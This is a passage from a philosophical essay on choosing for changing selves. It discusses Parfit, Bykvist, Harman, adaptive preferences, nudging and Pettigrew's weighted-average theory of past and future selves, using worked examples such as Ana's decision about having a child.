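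A claim of this kind can still fail. If Margo refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, she was wrong about the facts, and her happiness removes the reason for the directive. If she thought a life without her intellect was degrading however pleasant it felt, her happiness doesn't prove her wrong, but her old preference has to be weighed against what she would lose without the antibiotics, which is everything she now enjoys. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaworska argues that a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life. That seems right, and it is a good reason to treat the pneumonia.

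The case for honouring a person's past preferences is stronger when doing so would burden them little now. Franklin-Hall describes Mr Amato, who is content in a care home where he wanders about half-dressed. He used to think propriety essential to living with dignity, but he no longer minds. If the staff can help him to dress without distressing him, they should, for his sake as well as his children's.

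Ana has no such impairment. If she vowed at twenty never to have children and has since thought better of it, she doesn't have to count the vow against having one. If she has a child and comes to see things as Don does, she likewise won't have to give any weight to the 6 she now assigns to staying childless.

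## Should people choose by the preferences they will come to have?

Ana can ignore a vow that she made at twenty and has since rejected. She has less reason to ignore the rating of 9 that she would give to life as a mother. Although she holds neither preference today, her future self as a mother would have to live with the decision for decades, unlike her twenty-year-old self.

### Present aims and whole lives

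Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compares two theories of rationality that conflict in such cases. According to the self-interest theory, a person has most reason to do whatever would make her life as a whole go best for her, and every part of her future counts equally. According to the present-aim theory, she has most reason to do what would best fulfil the desires and values she has when she acts.

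Parfit distinguishes several versions of the present-aim theory. The simplest counts whatever desires a person has. A deliberative version counts the desires she would have if she knew the facts and thought clearly. A critical version adds that some patterns of concern are irrational even in someone who makes no factual mistakes. Parfit imagines a man who cares normally about his future, except that he never cares what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, and a critical present-aim theorist can call that irrational.

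A present-aim theorist need not live for the moment. Most people want their future to go well, and when they save for old age they are acting on that present desire. But Parfit argues that the present-aim and self-interest theories can still conflict for someone who is thinking clearly, even if we measure self-interest purely by fulfilled desires, because people's strongest desires change over their lives. For example, Fernando's present aims favour the gift to charity, but a theory that counts the desires of his whole life must also count his many years of wanting the money for his children.

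Parfit's case for the present-aim theory rests on a comparison with morality. Many moral theories require people to be impartial between themselves and others. A self-interest theorist rejects this, asking why he should make sacrifices for other people. A present-aim theorist can then ask him why he should make sacrifices for desires he doesn't have yet. If something can be a reason for one person and not for another, it is hard to see why it can't be a reason at one time and not at another. Parfit compares the self-interest theory to a country fighting on two fronts, because its replies to either morality or the present-aim theory help the other.

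The obvious answer is that Fernando's retired self is still Fernando. Thomas Nagel developed this thought in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). If a woman will need to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks, she has a reason to start learning it now, whether or not she wants to. Nagel thought that someone who sees no such reason fails to regard the present as just one time among others in her life.

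A present-aim theorist can say that the traveller already wants her trip to go well. But even if she didn't care, she would still seem to have a reason to learn. Shemmer explains in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that Parfit regards this as a serious problem for theories that derive all reasons from desires. Shemmer thinks Parfit is only partly right about people's intuitions here, but agrees that future reasons sometimes have authority now.

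The Rome example is easy because nothing the traveller will want there conflicts with what she values today. Nagel also considered a young man who values risk and strong emotion but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. Nagel allowed that the young man may give those later values no weight if he is convinced they are worthless. So even on Nagel's argument, someone may reject a future preference because he rejects the values behind it. Ignoring future pain or need is much harder to justify, because these will be bad for him whatever he comes to value.

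Present aims can also guide someone who can't predict how she will change. *Choosing to be changed* gives the example of Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is thinking of working in a hospital in Syria. She can't know what the work will be like or how it will affect her. But she knows that she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and this justifies going, however it changes her.

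That seems right if Julia returns with different tastes and friends. Suppose, though, that nearly every doctor who goes comes back unable to care about medicine. Julia could count this against going, because she now wants to remain a good doctor. But on a present-aim theory, her future preferences count only if something she cares about today gives her a reason to count them. If Julia were indifferent to her later happiness, her later misery would not count at all on the simplest version of the theory.

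### Letting each self judge its own life

Another approach is to judge prudence by the person's own idea of a good life. But Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, points out that this idea changes as the person does, so we need to know which version to use. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, argues that what someone should prudently do depends on how she feels about a life while she is leading it, not on how she would have felt about a life she never leads.

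In his 2007 paper, Bykvist illustrates the idea with cases like the one below. A positive number means a person likes a life, a negative number means she dislikes it, and 0 means she is neutral.

| | Rating of life A | Rating of life B |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life A | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life B | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist concludes that B is better for her, although A seems better because she will prefer it whichever life she leads. His reason is that she will be indifferent to A if she leads it, but will like B if she leads that. He compares only these two ratings, 0 and 6, and ignores how she would rate the life she doesn't lead.

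It may seem strange to overrule a preference that she would have in either life. Bykvist replies that a rule of following such preferences can go round in a circle. Suppose there are three lives, and her ranking depends on which one she leads:

- in the first life, she ranks the third life best, then the first, then the second;
- in the second, she ranks the first best, then the second, then the third;
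- in the third, she ranks the second best, then the third, then the first.

She would prefer the first life to the second whichever of the two she lived, so the rule implies that the first is better. By the same reasoning, the second is better than the third and the third is better than the first. None of the three lives is therefore best under the rule, even though each of her rankings is consistent.

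Someone who leads life B may also regret missing A. Bykvist thinks we shouldn't subtract anything for this, because her rating of 6 already covers her whole life, including any regret she feels.

Bykvist's example needs very little comparison between selves, since a life that someone likes ranks above one she is indifferent to. Ana would probably like either life, so his view favours having the child, by 9 to 6, only if her later selves' preferences are measured on the same scale. Bykvist suggests measuring how strongly each self prefers its own life to something it is neutral about, but this gives the scales a common zero without a common unit.

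The view gives no independent weight to what Ana wants now. This is a problem when a change makes someone content by damaging them, as in Paul's lobotomy example. Bykvist's model includes only "laundered" preferences, meaning those that meet whatever standards of rationality, autonomy and authenticity a theory of well-being sets. Those standards would have to exclude the lobotomy patient's contentment but not that of a mother who has come to love her child.

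### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often treat their future approval of an act as a reason to do it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she could work on a paper or go to the cinema. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. This reasoning looks good, but she thinks the same inference fails in other cases.

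In one case, a fourteen-year-old is considering having a baby. If she has one, she will love him and be glad he exists. In another, the parents of a deaf baby must decide whether to give him a cochlear implant, a device that would let him understand speech. If they don't, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult whose friendships, interests and character depend a lot on his deafness. His parents will love him as he is and won't wish he had become someone very different. Harman thinks the girl should still wait and the parents should still choose the implant.

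She sets aside gladness that comes from a mistake, such as the satisfaction of someone on a drug that makes terrible choices seem wonderful. The girl's gladness would not come from a mistake. Years later, she could see that waiting would have given her a better education and an easier life, and still reasonably be glad she had her son.

Harman traces the inference to the principle that if you reasonably expect to prefer something later, and you won't be less informed or a worse judge by then, you should prefer it now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible, because beliefs are supposed to be true and the truth doesn't change in the meantime. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love. A mother's love for her son gives her a reason to be glad she had him, and the girl doesn't have that reason yet. By contrast, when Harman expects to be glad that she worked on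 her paper, her gladness is evidence that working is the better choice.

The deafness example is more controversial, because Harman assumes that being deaf is worse than hearing, which many deaf people deny. However, she can refute the principle without that assumption. She only needs to show that the fact that the parents would later be glad they left their baby deaf doesn't by itself mean they ought to prefer doing so.

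Ana would be glad of either choice, so if later gladness showed that she should make a choice, she should both have a child and stay childless. Harman also rejects the weaker inference that both choices are reasonable because Ana would be glad of either. Both may well be reasonable, but her gladness isn't enough to show it. If the fourteen-year-old waits, has a different child in her twenties and loves him, she will be glad she waited, but this doesn't make it reasonable to have a baby at fourteen.

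Part of the reason is that some of her 9 may come from attachment to a particular child who doesn't exist yet. That attachment will give her a reason not to wish the child away, but she can't use that reason when deciding whether to have him. She can still count the relationship as one of the good things in a mother's life, but it would be a mistake to count it a second time on the grounds that she will be glad to have it.

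Pettigrew instead says that "I'll be glad I did it" leaves out what a person wants now and also compares the wrong future ratings. A mother who is glad she had her child is comparing the 9 she gives motherhood with the 2 she gives childlessness. Ana should compare that 9 with the 6 she would give childlessness if she stayed childless.

One of his examples shows why this matters. A laboratory cafeteria offers two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you eat the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both desserts, the sorbet slightly more, and then you eat the chocolate ice cream. You will wish you had the other dessert only if you choose the first menu. But it is obviously better to eat something you love than something you hate.

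For the same reason, Pettigrew finds everyday uses of the inference less convincing than Harman does. Someone who goes for a run because she will be glad she did hasn't yet considered how much she wants to stay in, or how happy she would be after watching a film instead.

### Sour grapes

People can also be happy with what they have because they have stopped wanting what they can't get. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, preferences that have adjusted to the options a person has. He asked why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if its restrictions have shaped those wants.

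Suppose a woman rates having a child at 9 and staying childless at 4, and then learns that she is infertile. Over the next year, her rating of having a child gradually falls to 3, though she has learned nothing new about parents' lives. Her life now matches her preferences, but only because she no longer prefers having a child.

Elster did not object to every adjustment of this kind. The Stoics advised people to train themselves to want only what they could have, and someone who follows their advice knows what she is doing and why, whereas the fox does not choose to change his mind. Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. A man who has lived in both a city and a village may prefer the village because he knows what each is like. Learned preferences usually last when a person's options change again, while adaptive ones tend to reverse. If a new treatment enabled the infertile woman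 to conceive and her old wish returned at once, her contentment would probably have been adaptive.

This test is of little use to Ana. If she had a child, her rating of childlessness would fall from 6 to 2 just as she lost the option of a childless life. She might care less about that life because she loved her child or because she could no longer have it, and she couldn't restore the option to find out which.

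The larger problem is how other people should respond to adaptive preferences. Women who have never been allowed to go to school may say they don't want an education. The economist Amartya Sen warned that people in lasting poverty can learn to be satisfied with very little. If we take their satisfaction at face value, a government can cite it as a reason to do nothing, and can even satisfy more preferences by keeping expectations low.

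But if we discount satisfaction whenever it has adjusted to circumstances, we will also discount the judgment of disabled people who say their lives are good. That can be insulting, and it can be wrong, since healthy people often overestimate how miserable illness makes daily life. Everyone's preferences adapt to some extent, and the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has objected that people who single out the preferences of the disabled usually assume that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute.

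Harman offers a partial solution. Some deaf adults are glad that nobody cured their deafness when they were babies, and they conclude that nobody should cure it in other babies. Harman accepts that their preference is reasonable, because deafness has shaped who they are, but rejects the conclusion, because it has not yet shaped a newborn. So we can take deaf adults' attachment to their lives seriously without treating it as a guide to what other people should choose. But Harman also thinks that hearing would have been better for these adults, and those who see deafness as just a different way of living may find this as insulting as being told that their preferences are distorted. Pettigrew rejects her analysis of the arguments in the disability rights literature.

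How much weight a preference deserves depends on what someone wants to use it to justify. If a woman says she is content, that is some evidence that her life is going well and a strong reason not to force a change on her. It is a much weaker reason to deny her an option such as schooling, which does her no harm if she turns it down. This reasoning doesn't help the parents of a deaf baby, who can't just wait and let their child decide, because cochlear implants work best when surgeons fit them early.

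### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Governments can also influence what people come to prefer. A nudge presents a choice in a way that steers people towards one option without removing the others or making them much harder to choose. For example, a menu might list the healthy dishes at the top. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea in *Nudge* (2008), wanted nudges to leave people better off "as judged by themselves".

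Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, spells out the test. We imagine asking a person, after the nudge, whether she is glad of it, supposing she has all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought. We have to ask about the nudge as well as the choice, because someone who would rather make her own mistakes might be glad she ate the salad but resent the person who steered her towards it.

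Even in simple cases, we need to know which habits are irrational. Suppose a worker pays £140 a month into her pension and would keep it there because she cares little about her retired self, but a nudge would get her to pay £200. If caring so little is irrational, the test removes that attitude and she approves of the nudge. If it is reasonable, the attitude stays and she may object. Pettigrew thinks the government should nearly always use the person's own view of what is rational, unless she holds that view only because of misleading evidence.

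The test works well for the salad, because the diner wants to be healthy both before and after lunch. Paul and Sunstein showed in 2019 that the test fails when a nudge changes people's values. In Pettigrew's version, a man prefers to remain childless, but the government nudges him into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge. The nudge therefore passes the test, but only because it changed the values he judges it by. The test has the same flaw as "I'll be glad I did it", except that someone else is now making the choice.

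A natural solution is to ask him both before and after. The nudge to adopt does not pass this test, since he would have objected beforehand. But Pettigrew describes another man for whom this test does not work either.

| | Staying childless | Being a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 120 | 128 |
| Afterwards, if he adopts | 8 | 12 |
| Afterwards, if he doesn't | 120 | 128 |

This man prefers parenthood at every point, so a nudge to adopt passes both times. But if he adopts, he will lead a life he rates at 12 instead of one he would rate at 120. Pettigrew thinks the man should stay childless and live with the slight regret. The example also counts against the principle, which Harman discusses but leaves open, that people should do something if they will be glad to have done it and would regret not doing it.

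Pettigrew would still apply the test at both times, but using the man's aggregate utility for each outcome, which is a weighted average over the selves he would have in that outcome. If his present self gets three-quarters of the weight and his later self a quarter, then before the decision parenthood scores 99 and childlessness scores 120, so the nudge fails the test, as Pettigrew thinks it should.

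The government nudged the first man against his wishes, and this was the original example of a nudge that seemed wrong. Surprisingly, it passes the repaired test. Pettigrew supposes that the man now gives childlessness 12 and parenthood 8, but that as a father he would give parenthood 128. The nudge passes because, with the same weights, parenthood scores 38 and childlessness 12, and he would still favour parenthood afterwards.

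This result depends heavily on the 128, which is so large that parenthood wins as long as the father's self gets more than a thirtieth of the weight. In Ana's case, the self who is a mother would need more than half. If Ana gave that self a quarter, having a child would score only 4.5 against 6, and the government shouldn't nudge her towards it. So the repaired test can allow a nudge because it would change someone's values dramatically, when it would have ruled out the nudge if the change were smaller. Pettigrew does let people give less weight to a future self whose values seem alien to them, but the first man would have to give the father almost none for the test to rule out the nudge.

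To apply the test, a government would also need to know people's weights. Pettigrew suggests looking at what people say about their future selves and at their past choices, but he accepts that many people have never settled on any weights. For these people, he would allow a nudge only if there were strong evidence that, both before and after the nudge, they would set weights that favoured it.

Some paternalists would go further and let the government choose the goal whenever people haven't settled on one. Pettigrew objects because of the power governments have. He doesn't rely on the objection that this violates people's autonomy, because on many accounts people are autonomous if they endorse their values and how they acquired them, as the happy father would. He compares such nudges to party political propaganda in schools, which would be wrong even if the pupils grew up to be grateful for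 it.

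## Can the preferences of a whole life be combined?

The weighted average that Pettigrew uses to repair the test for nudges comes from his general answer to the problem of changing preferences, the Aggregate Utility Solution. He treats a person as a kind of collective whose members are her past, present and possible future selves. The present self decides for all of them until, as Pettigrew puts it in a later essay, it steps down and the next self takes over. Ana's problem then resembles the problem of how a group should combine the opinions of members who disagree, which economists have studied since the 1950s.

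### What to combine

A group can combine its members' rankings of the options into a single ranking, as in an election. Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no method always meets three modest conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. No single member should always get their way. And the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how its members rank those two.

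Pettigrew would happily give up the last condition. His main complaint is that rankings leave out how strongly people prefer things. Suppose three voters give option A utilities of 10, 4 and 7, and option B utilities of 1, 5 and 3. A has the higher average, 7 to 3. Three other voters give A utilities of 5, 1 and 6, and B utilities of 4, 10 and 4. They rank the options the same way as the first three, but now B has the higher average, 6 to 4. Any method that uses only rankings must give the same result for both groups.

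Another possibility is to average the members' expected utilities. In one of his examples, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which may be a biopic of the president or a political drama set in the city. Both assign a utility of 0 to staying at home. Maura assigns 3 to the biopic and −5 to the drama, and she is 75% confident that the film is the biopic, so her expected utility of going is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × −5 = 1. Noni assigns −5 to the biopic and 3 to the drama, and she is 75% confident that it is the drama, so her expected utility is also 1. Both want to go, and any average of their expected utilities favours going.

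But each of them is counting on a film that the other would hate. If we average their utilities before considering their beliefs, the biopic and the drama each score −1, so they should stay at home whichever film is showing. Pettigrew thinks a group needn't preserve an agreement that its members reached for such different reasons. He would combine the reasons first, then calculate the expected utility.

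He doesn't average beliefs at all. Ana's selves all want beliefs that fit the facts, so none of them can complain if she uses her present credences, provided that these reflect all her evidence. A later self could complain if Ana used only her present utilities, because the two selves don't share an aim in the same way. The score of an act *a* is therefore:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s if a) × Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ × Uₛ,ᵢ(a)

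- *s* is one way things could turn out, including what she would value at each time;
- P(s if a) is her present credence that things would turn out that way if she did *a*;
- Uₛ,ᵢ(a) is the utility that her self at time *i* would give to that outcome;
- αₛ,ᵢ is the weight of that self. No weight is negative, and the weights within each *s* add up to 1.

The film example also shows a weakness in this method, because the answer can depend on how finely the outcomes are described. If Maura and Noni describe the outing only as "seeing *Washington*", each gives it a utility of 1 and they should go, but if they distinguish the biopic from the drama, they should stay at home. Matthias Hild showed that the answer can keep switching as the descriptions get finer. Pettigrew gives a similar case, about adopting a girl called Sophie. Adoption scores higher, by 2 to 1, on a coarse description, but lower,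 by 0 to 1, once he distinguishes an introverted Sophie from an extroverted one, because his later selves might care a great deal about which she was. He proposes describing outcomes finely enough to include everything that any of the person's selves would care about. That gives a definite answer in principle, but someone without children may not be able to list everything a parent cares about.

### Ana's weighted average

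Suppose Ana ignores her past selves, gives her present self a weight of *w*, and gives the rest, 1 − *w*, to the self who will live with the decision. Then:

- having a child scores 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w;
- staying childless scores 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6.

The two scores are equal when *w* is 0.5. If her present self gets less than half the weight, she should have the child, and if it gets more than half, she should stay childless. Pettigrew leaves out the 2 that she would give childlessness if she were a mother, because he averages only over the selves who would exist in each outcome.

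Two of the views about whose preferences count are special cases of this formula. When *w* is 1, Ana follows only her present preferences, as in the simplest present-aim theory. When *w* is 0, she compares how each later self would rate its own life, as Bykvist recommends. Pettigrew admitted in his earlier paper on transformative experience that the formula does little more than let people state the hard questions precisely.

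Ana can also use this method when she doesn't know how she will change. Suppose her credence is 0.7 that as a mother she would give having a child a 9, and 0.3 that she would give it a 1. Having a child then scores 0.7 × (3*w* + 9(1 − *w*)) + 0.3 × (3*w* + 1(1 − *w*)), or 6.6 − 3.6*w*. This is more than 6 only if *w* is below one-sixth, so the preferences she would have as a mother must get more than five-sixths of the weight, rather than more than half, to justify having a child.

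### Putting two selves on one scale

All these results depend on the common scale that Ana's table assumes. If we halve the mother's numbers, as we did when testing the fixed utility function, having a child scores 3w + 4.5(1 − w) = 4.5 − 1.5w, which is less than 6 whatever the weights are.

| Weight on Ana's present self | Having a child | Having a child, with the mother's scale halved | Staying childless |
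|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3.8 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The selves' scales need a common zero as well as a common unit. In a group with fixed members, adding 3 to every number one member gives raises every option's score equally, so the same option wins. But the mother exists only if Ana has a child, so adding 3 to her numbers, making them 12 and 5, raises the score for having a child but not the score for staying childless. The two options then tie when *w* is two-thirds rather than a half.

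Economists usually measure a person's utilities by offering her gambles. In an example from *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell 2023), the best outcome gets 10 and the worst gets 0. If she is indifferent between a third outcome for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, the third is worth 7.5 to her. The economist John Harsanyi illustrated the idea with a person who risks his life escaping a despotic government to go to university. We can be fairly sure he values a university education very highly.

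This gives each self its own scale. Pettigrew credits the philosopher R. A. Briggs with first raising the problem of comparing such scales, in 2015, and considers several ways to connect them. One is to set every self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. He objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining worse tortures. Each new torture becomes his worst outcome and takes the value 0, which raises the value of everything above it, including a lemon ice cream. But Michael doesn't like ice cream any more than he did before.

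Another approach is to find two things that a person values exactly as much as she used to. Aneri might say that joining the police hasn't changed how much she values chocolate or vanilla ice cream. But utilities apply to whole outcomes, and every whole outcome includes her career. Once she is a police officer who values conformity, she rates a life of police work and chocolate ice cream more highly than before. The difference in value between having chocolate and having vanilla has stayed the same, which gives her earlier and later utilities a common unit but not a common zero.

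Pettigrew therefore proposes matching intervals. A person compares the change in her rating of one outcome over time with the difference between her ratings of two outcomes at a single time. Suppose Ana now rates a childless life 6 if she is healthy and 0 if she is in constant pain. As a mother, she judges that her rating of life with a child has risen by as much as that difference, so it has gone from 3 to 9. She also judges that her rating of a childless life has fallen by the difference between her earlier ratings of living childless in her favourite city (6) and in a town she disliked (2), so it has gone from 6 to 2. These two matches fix both the zero and the unit of the mother's scale.

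This seems more feasible than asking people how strong their desires are in absolute terms. But the mother has to remember how strongly she felt before she changed, and her memory may be as unreliable as that of religious converts describing their former selves. Ana also needs the answer before she decides, so she has to predict a comparison that only her later self could make. And Pettigrew's method can measure how much a desire has grown only if there is a fact about it. Someone who doubts that there is will not accept the matches as evidence, since each match already compares utilities at different times.

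Randell raises a separate problem with the gambles used to measure each self's utilities. The method assumes that a chance of something good matters only because the good thing might happen. But mountaineers value climbing partly because it is risky, and Randell thinks many transformative experiences are similar. A new teacher risks becoming as jaded as some of her colleagues, and if she doesn't, part of her pride comes from having faced that risk. When risk contributes to an experience's value, a person's willingness to gamble for it doesn't accurately measure that value.

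Pettigrew already accepts that the method sometimes goes wrong, and compares it to a thermometer. He thinks strengths of desire also show up in other ways, such as how disappointed someone is when she doesn't get what she wants. So Randell's objection shows that Ana's strengths of desire are harder to measure in the cases where she most needs the numbers, but not that she has none to average.

### Why take an average?

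A group could combine its members' utilities by taking the median, or by multiplying them and taking a root. Pettigrew argues for a weighted average, starting from the idea that a compromise shouldn't be further from anyone's opinion than it needs to be. He calls this the principle of minimal mutilation and illustrates it with three friends choosing between the cinema and darts.

| | Omar | Pepijn | Quentin | First compromise | Second compromise |
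|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Darts | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

We can plot each pair of numbers as a point and measure the straight-line distances between the points. The first compromise is 5.8 units from Omar, 8.2 from Pepijn and 2 from Quentin. The second is 3.6 units from Omar, 5.4 from Pepijn and 1 from Quentin. It is closer to all three, so the group has no reason to pick the first.

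Only the second compromise is a weighted average of the friends' utilities. A theorem that goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti shows that for any compromise that isn't a weighted average, there is another that is closer to every member, and that no weighted average can be improved on in this way.

The argument depends on using straight-line distance, which Pettigrew defends with five conditions. One is that if two people agree on which of two options is better, and one of them swaps her ratings of those options, the distance between the two people grows. Even if we accept all five conditions, Ana learns very little from the theorem. If her weights can differ from one outcome to another, as the formula allows, any score between 3 and 9 for having a child is a weighted average of her two ratings, so the score depends almost entirely on which weights she uses.

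### Setting the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality puts almost no constraints on the weights we give our past, present and future selves. In his later essay, he says we have something like a moral duty to give some weight to future selves, since our decisions affect them, and to past selves whose sacrifices we benefit from. But he leaves open how much weight each should get.

One possible guide is closeness in time. People often want good things sooner rather than later, partly because they may not live to enjoy the later ones. Pettigrew shows that this can't be the whole reason. Suppose someone would rather have one block of chocolate today than two in a week, even though she values the second block as much as the first. If the risk of death were her only reason for preferring the single block, she would have to think she was at least 50% likely to die within the week.

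Parfit's explanation is that people share more memories, beliefs, hopes and fears with the person they will be tomorrow than with the person they will be in thirty years. He thinks we can reasonably care less about a future self when these psychological connections are weaker, just as we can reasonably do more for a close friend than for a stranger. Pettigrew counts shared values among these connections too.

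So far the example has given Ana only one later self, but suppose she would be a mother for forty years. If each of those years counts as much as the present one, her present self gets a weight of 1/41. If each year counts for 10% less than the year before, her present self gets about a tenth of the weight. In both cases she should have the child. Her present self gets more than half the weight only if each year counts for less than half as much as the one before, which would be an extreme bias towards the present. The weight also depends on how she divides up her life. If she counted months equally rather than years, her present self would get 1/481.

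But connections needn't fade steadily. Parenthood might change Ana so abruptly that she feels little connection to any of the mothers she could become. If she gave each year as a mother less than a fortieth of the weight she gives the present year, her present self would again get more than half of the total weight, and she should stay childless.

Pettigrew was uneasy about this kind of result in his earlier paper. If we give less weight to selves with unfamiliar values, a left-wing voter can largely ignore the right-winger she might become, which may seem reasonable. But he thought something would have gone wrong if he decided not to adopt a child just because the values he would have as a parent were so unlike his current ones. There is nothing wrong with having those values, and ignoring them because they are different looks parochial.

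Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that the theory therefore gives people little practical guidance. Whether Fernando should sign up to give part of his pension to charity depends entirely on his weights. Pettigrew's appeal to connectedness suggests that Fernando should favour his present, charitable self. But Burri imagines Fernanda, who would like to spend a tenth of her retirement savings on quirky portraits and knows that she will want to give the money to charity once she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit to the portraits. Burri thinks one could reasonably argue that Fernanda's later values should get more weight because they are morally better.

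The theory can allow for this by adding moral quality to the list of things that may affect the weights. But it could allow for many other considerations in the same way, and it gives Fernanda no method for balancing them. Burri still recommends the book to people who want practical guidance, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

### Selves who may never exist

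An ordinary group has the same members whichever option wins, but Ana's choice determines whether her later self will be a mother or a childless woman. If she consulted her present self and the mother about both lives, with equal weights, having a child would win by 6 to 4. If she consulted her present self and the later childless woman instead, staying childless would win by 6 to 3. Pettigrew avoids choosing between these groups by asking each possible later self only about the life she would lead.

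But, as with nudges, this lets a dramatic change of values count in its own favour. Suppose a drug would make Ana adore sorting gravel. She now scores a life of sorting gravel at 0, but after taking the drug she would score it at 100. Even if her present self gets three-quarters of the weight, that life scores 25 and easily beats the other two. To avoid this, she would have to give the gravel sorter less than 6% of the weight. She could justify this by saying that she has almost nothing in common with the gravel sorter, but she would then need to explain why the mother's unfamiliar values deserve more respect.

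One way to resist such changes is to favour actual preferences over merely possible ones. Ana already has her present preferences, while the mother's and the gravel sorter's may never exist. This gives her a reason to refuse the drug, however much she would enjoy its effects, and seems to give her a reason to stay childless too. But if she has a child anyway, the mother's preferences become actual, and the same principle then favours having had the child. So the principle can give people a reason to reject absurd changes, but whether it favours an ordinary change may depend on when they apply it.

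### Paying to change one's mind

Another objection is that the theory leaves people open to exploitation. According to Pettigrew, Arif Ahmed argued in 2018 that discounting the future as Parfit recommends makes a person's preferences reverse predictably, which a trader could use against her.

Suppose someone values a block of chocolate at 1 if she gets it today, 0.5 if she gets it tomorrow and 0.4 if she gets it the day after. On Monday, she has a voucher for four blocks on Tuesday, which she values at 4 × 0.5 = 2. A trader offers her six blocks on Wednesday instead, which she values at 6 × 0.4 = 2.4, so she gives him a tenth of a block to swap. On Tuesday, she values the six blocks at 6 × 0.5 = 3, while four blocks that day would be worth 4, so she gives him another tenth of a block to swap back. She ends up with the four blocks she started with, but has lost a fifth of a block by trading.

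This reversal wouldn't happen if the weight she gave to each later day fell by the same proportion. If she counted tomorrow at 0.5 and the next day at 0.25, she would prefer the four blocks on both Monday and Tuesday. But psychological connections don't fade so regularly. The Aggregate Utility Solution also allows such reversals when people's values change. Fernando could pay a fee today to arrange his charitable gift and, if the arrangement weren't binding, pay another in retirement to cancel it.

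Pettigrew accepts that people who set their weights this way can be exploited, but denies that this makes them irrational. They could avoid the reversals by always giving all their selves equal weight. He doesn't think rationality can require this, because it would alienate people from their own decisions. Ana would have to act on an average in which her current values counted for no more than those of any other year. His reply is fairly convincing when values change. Fernando's two fees are wasteful, but each pays for something he wants at the time, and we wouldn't call a country irrational because a new government spends money undoing the last one's work. The reply is less convincing for the woman with the chocolate, because her tastes are the same on both days.

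### One person or several?

L. A. Paul objects that the theory treats a person's future selves as other people. Pettigrew does write as if they were, describing duties to other selves and decisions made on their behalf. But when Ana gives something up for her retirement, she is the one who will retire, so she isn't being generous to someone else.

The formula doesn't depend on this way of talking, since it needs only one person's utilities at different times. In some ways, averaging is easier to defend if Ana is a single person. Critics of averaging across a society object that one person's gain doesn't compensate another for a loss, but Ana's later gain may well compensate her for what she gives up now.

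Paul's objection is stronger against the usual reason for giving distant selves less weight. Parfit's comparison with friends and strangers assumes that we may treat our future selves somewhat like other people. If Ana is the same person throughout, it is harder to explain why her satisfaction at fifty should count for less than her satisfaction today. Pettigrew could still appeal to alienation, since a person has a special relationship to the values she holds when she must decide.

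Bykvist's account of prudence implies a different objection, that Ana's present rating shouldn't count against a life she would be glad to lead. If she gives her present self 60% of the weight, having a child scores 5.4 and staying childless scores 6. She should therefore stay childless, although she would rate her life as a mother at 9 for decades and a childless life at only 6. Pettigrew could reply, as he did in Aneri's case, that counting only the later ratings makes it too easy to change one's values. That is a good reason to give the present self some weight, but it doesn't show that the weight should be 60% rather than 10%.

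Pettigrew argues in his book that higher-order preferences, meaning preferences about which values to have, should not set the weights on their own, because they would then have a veto over everything else a person wants. In a 2021 review, David Strohmaier suggests that readers may think these preferences deserve more than the three pages Pettigrew spends on them, especially since they return later in the book. Pettigrew had also pointed out in his earlier paper that higher-order preferences can change. He now values his friends above family life and is content with that priority, but if he adopted a child, he would probably reverse it and be content with that instead.

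## When is a change of values one a person can endorse?

People sometimes want their values to change, as Giang does when he hopes his friend Gail will make him less serious. If she does, he will have changed in a way he wanted to, and we may not need to decide whether to judge his new life by his old values or his new ones. Giang endorses this change. People can endorse a preference or the way they came to have it, and they always do so from some standpoint at some time.

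Giang might withdraw his endorsement if he knew Gail better or thought about frivolity for longer. One response is idealisation, the view that what counts is what a person would want if she were fully informed and had reflected carefully. Another is to consider how the change happens, for example whether she is directing it herself.

### The fully informed adviser

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) traces idealisation to John Stuart Mill, who compared two options by asking which one people prefer when they know both. Henry Sidgwick later wrote that a person would need a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting each thing would be like.

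A fully informed person may not want what an ordinary person needs. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the times, but her fully informed counterpart already knows them and doesn't want to look them up. Peter Railton and others therefore ask what the informed self would want the ordinary self to want. Philosophers call this kind of view an ideal-adviser theory.

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that desires make things good for us should want to correct those desires. We replace the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would be no reason to distrust it. Sobel replies that we can be wrong about what an option would be like, which is a fact independent of our desires. A woman who wants to marry her school sweetheart, and doesn't know how badly they would get on, wants a marriage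 she can't have. This is a good reason to correct her ignorance. It gives less support to imagining her calmer or kinder as well, since that changes how she responds to the facts.

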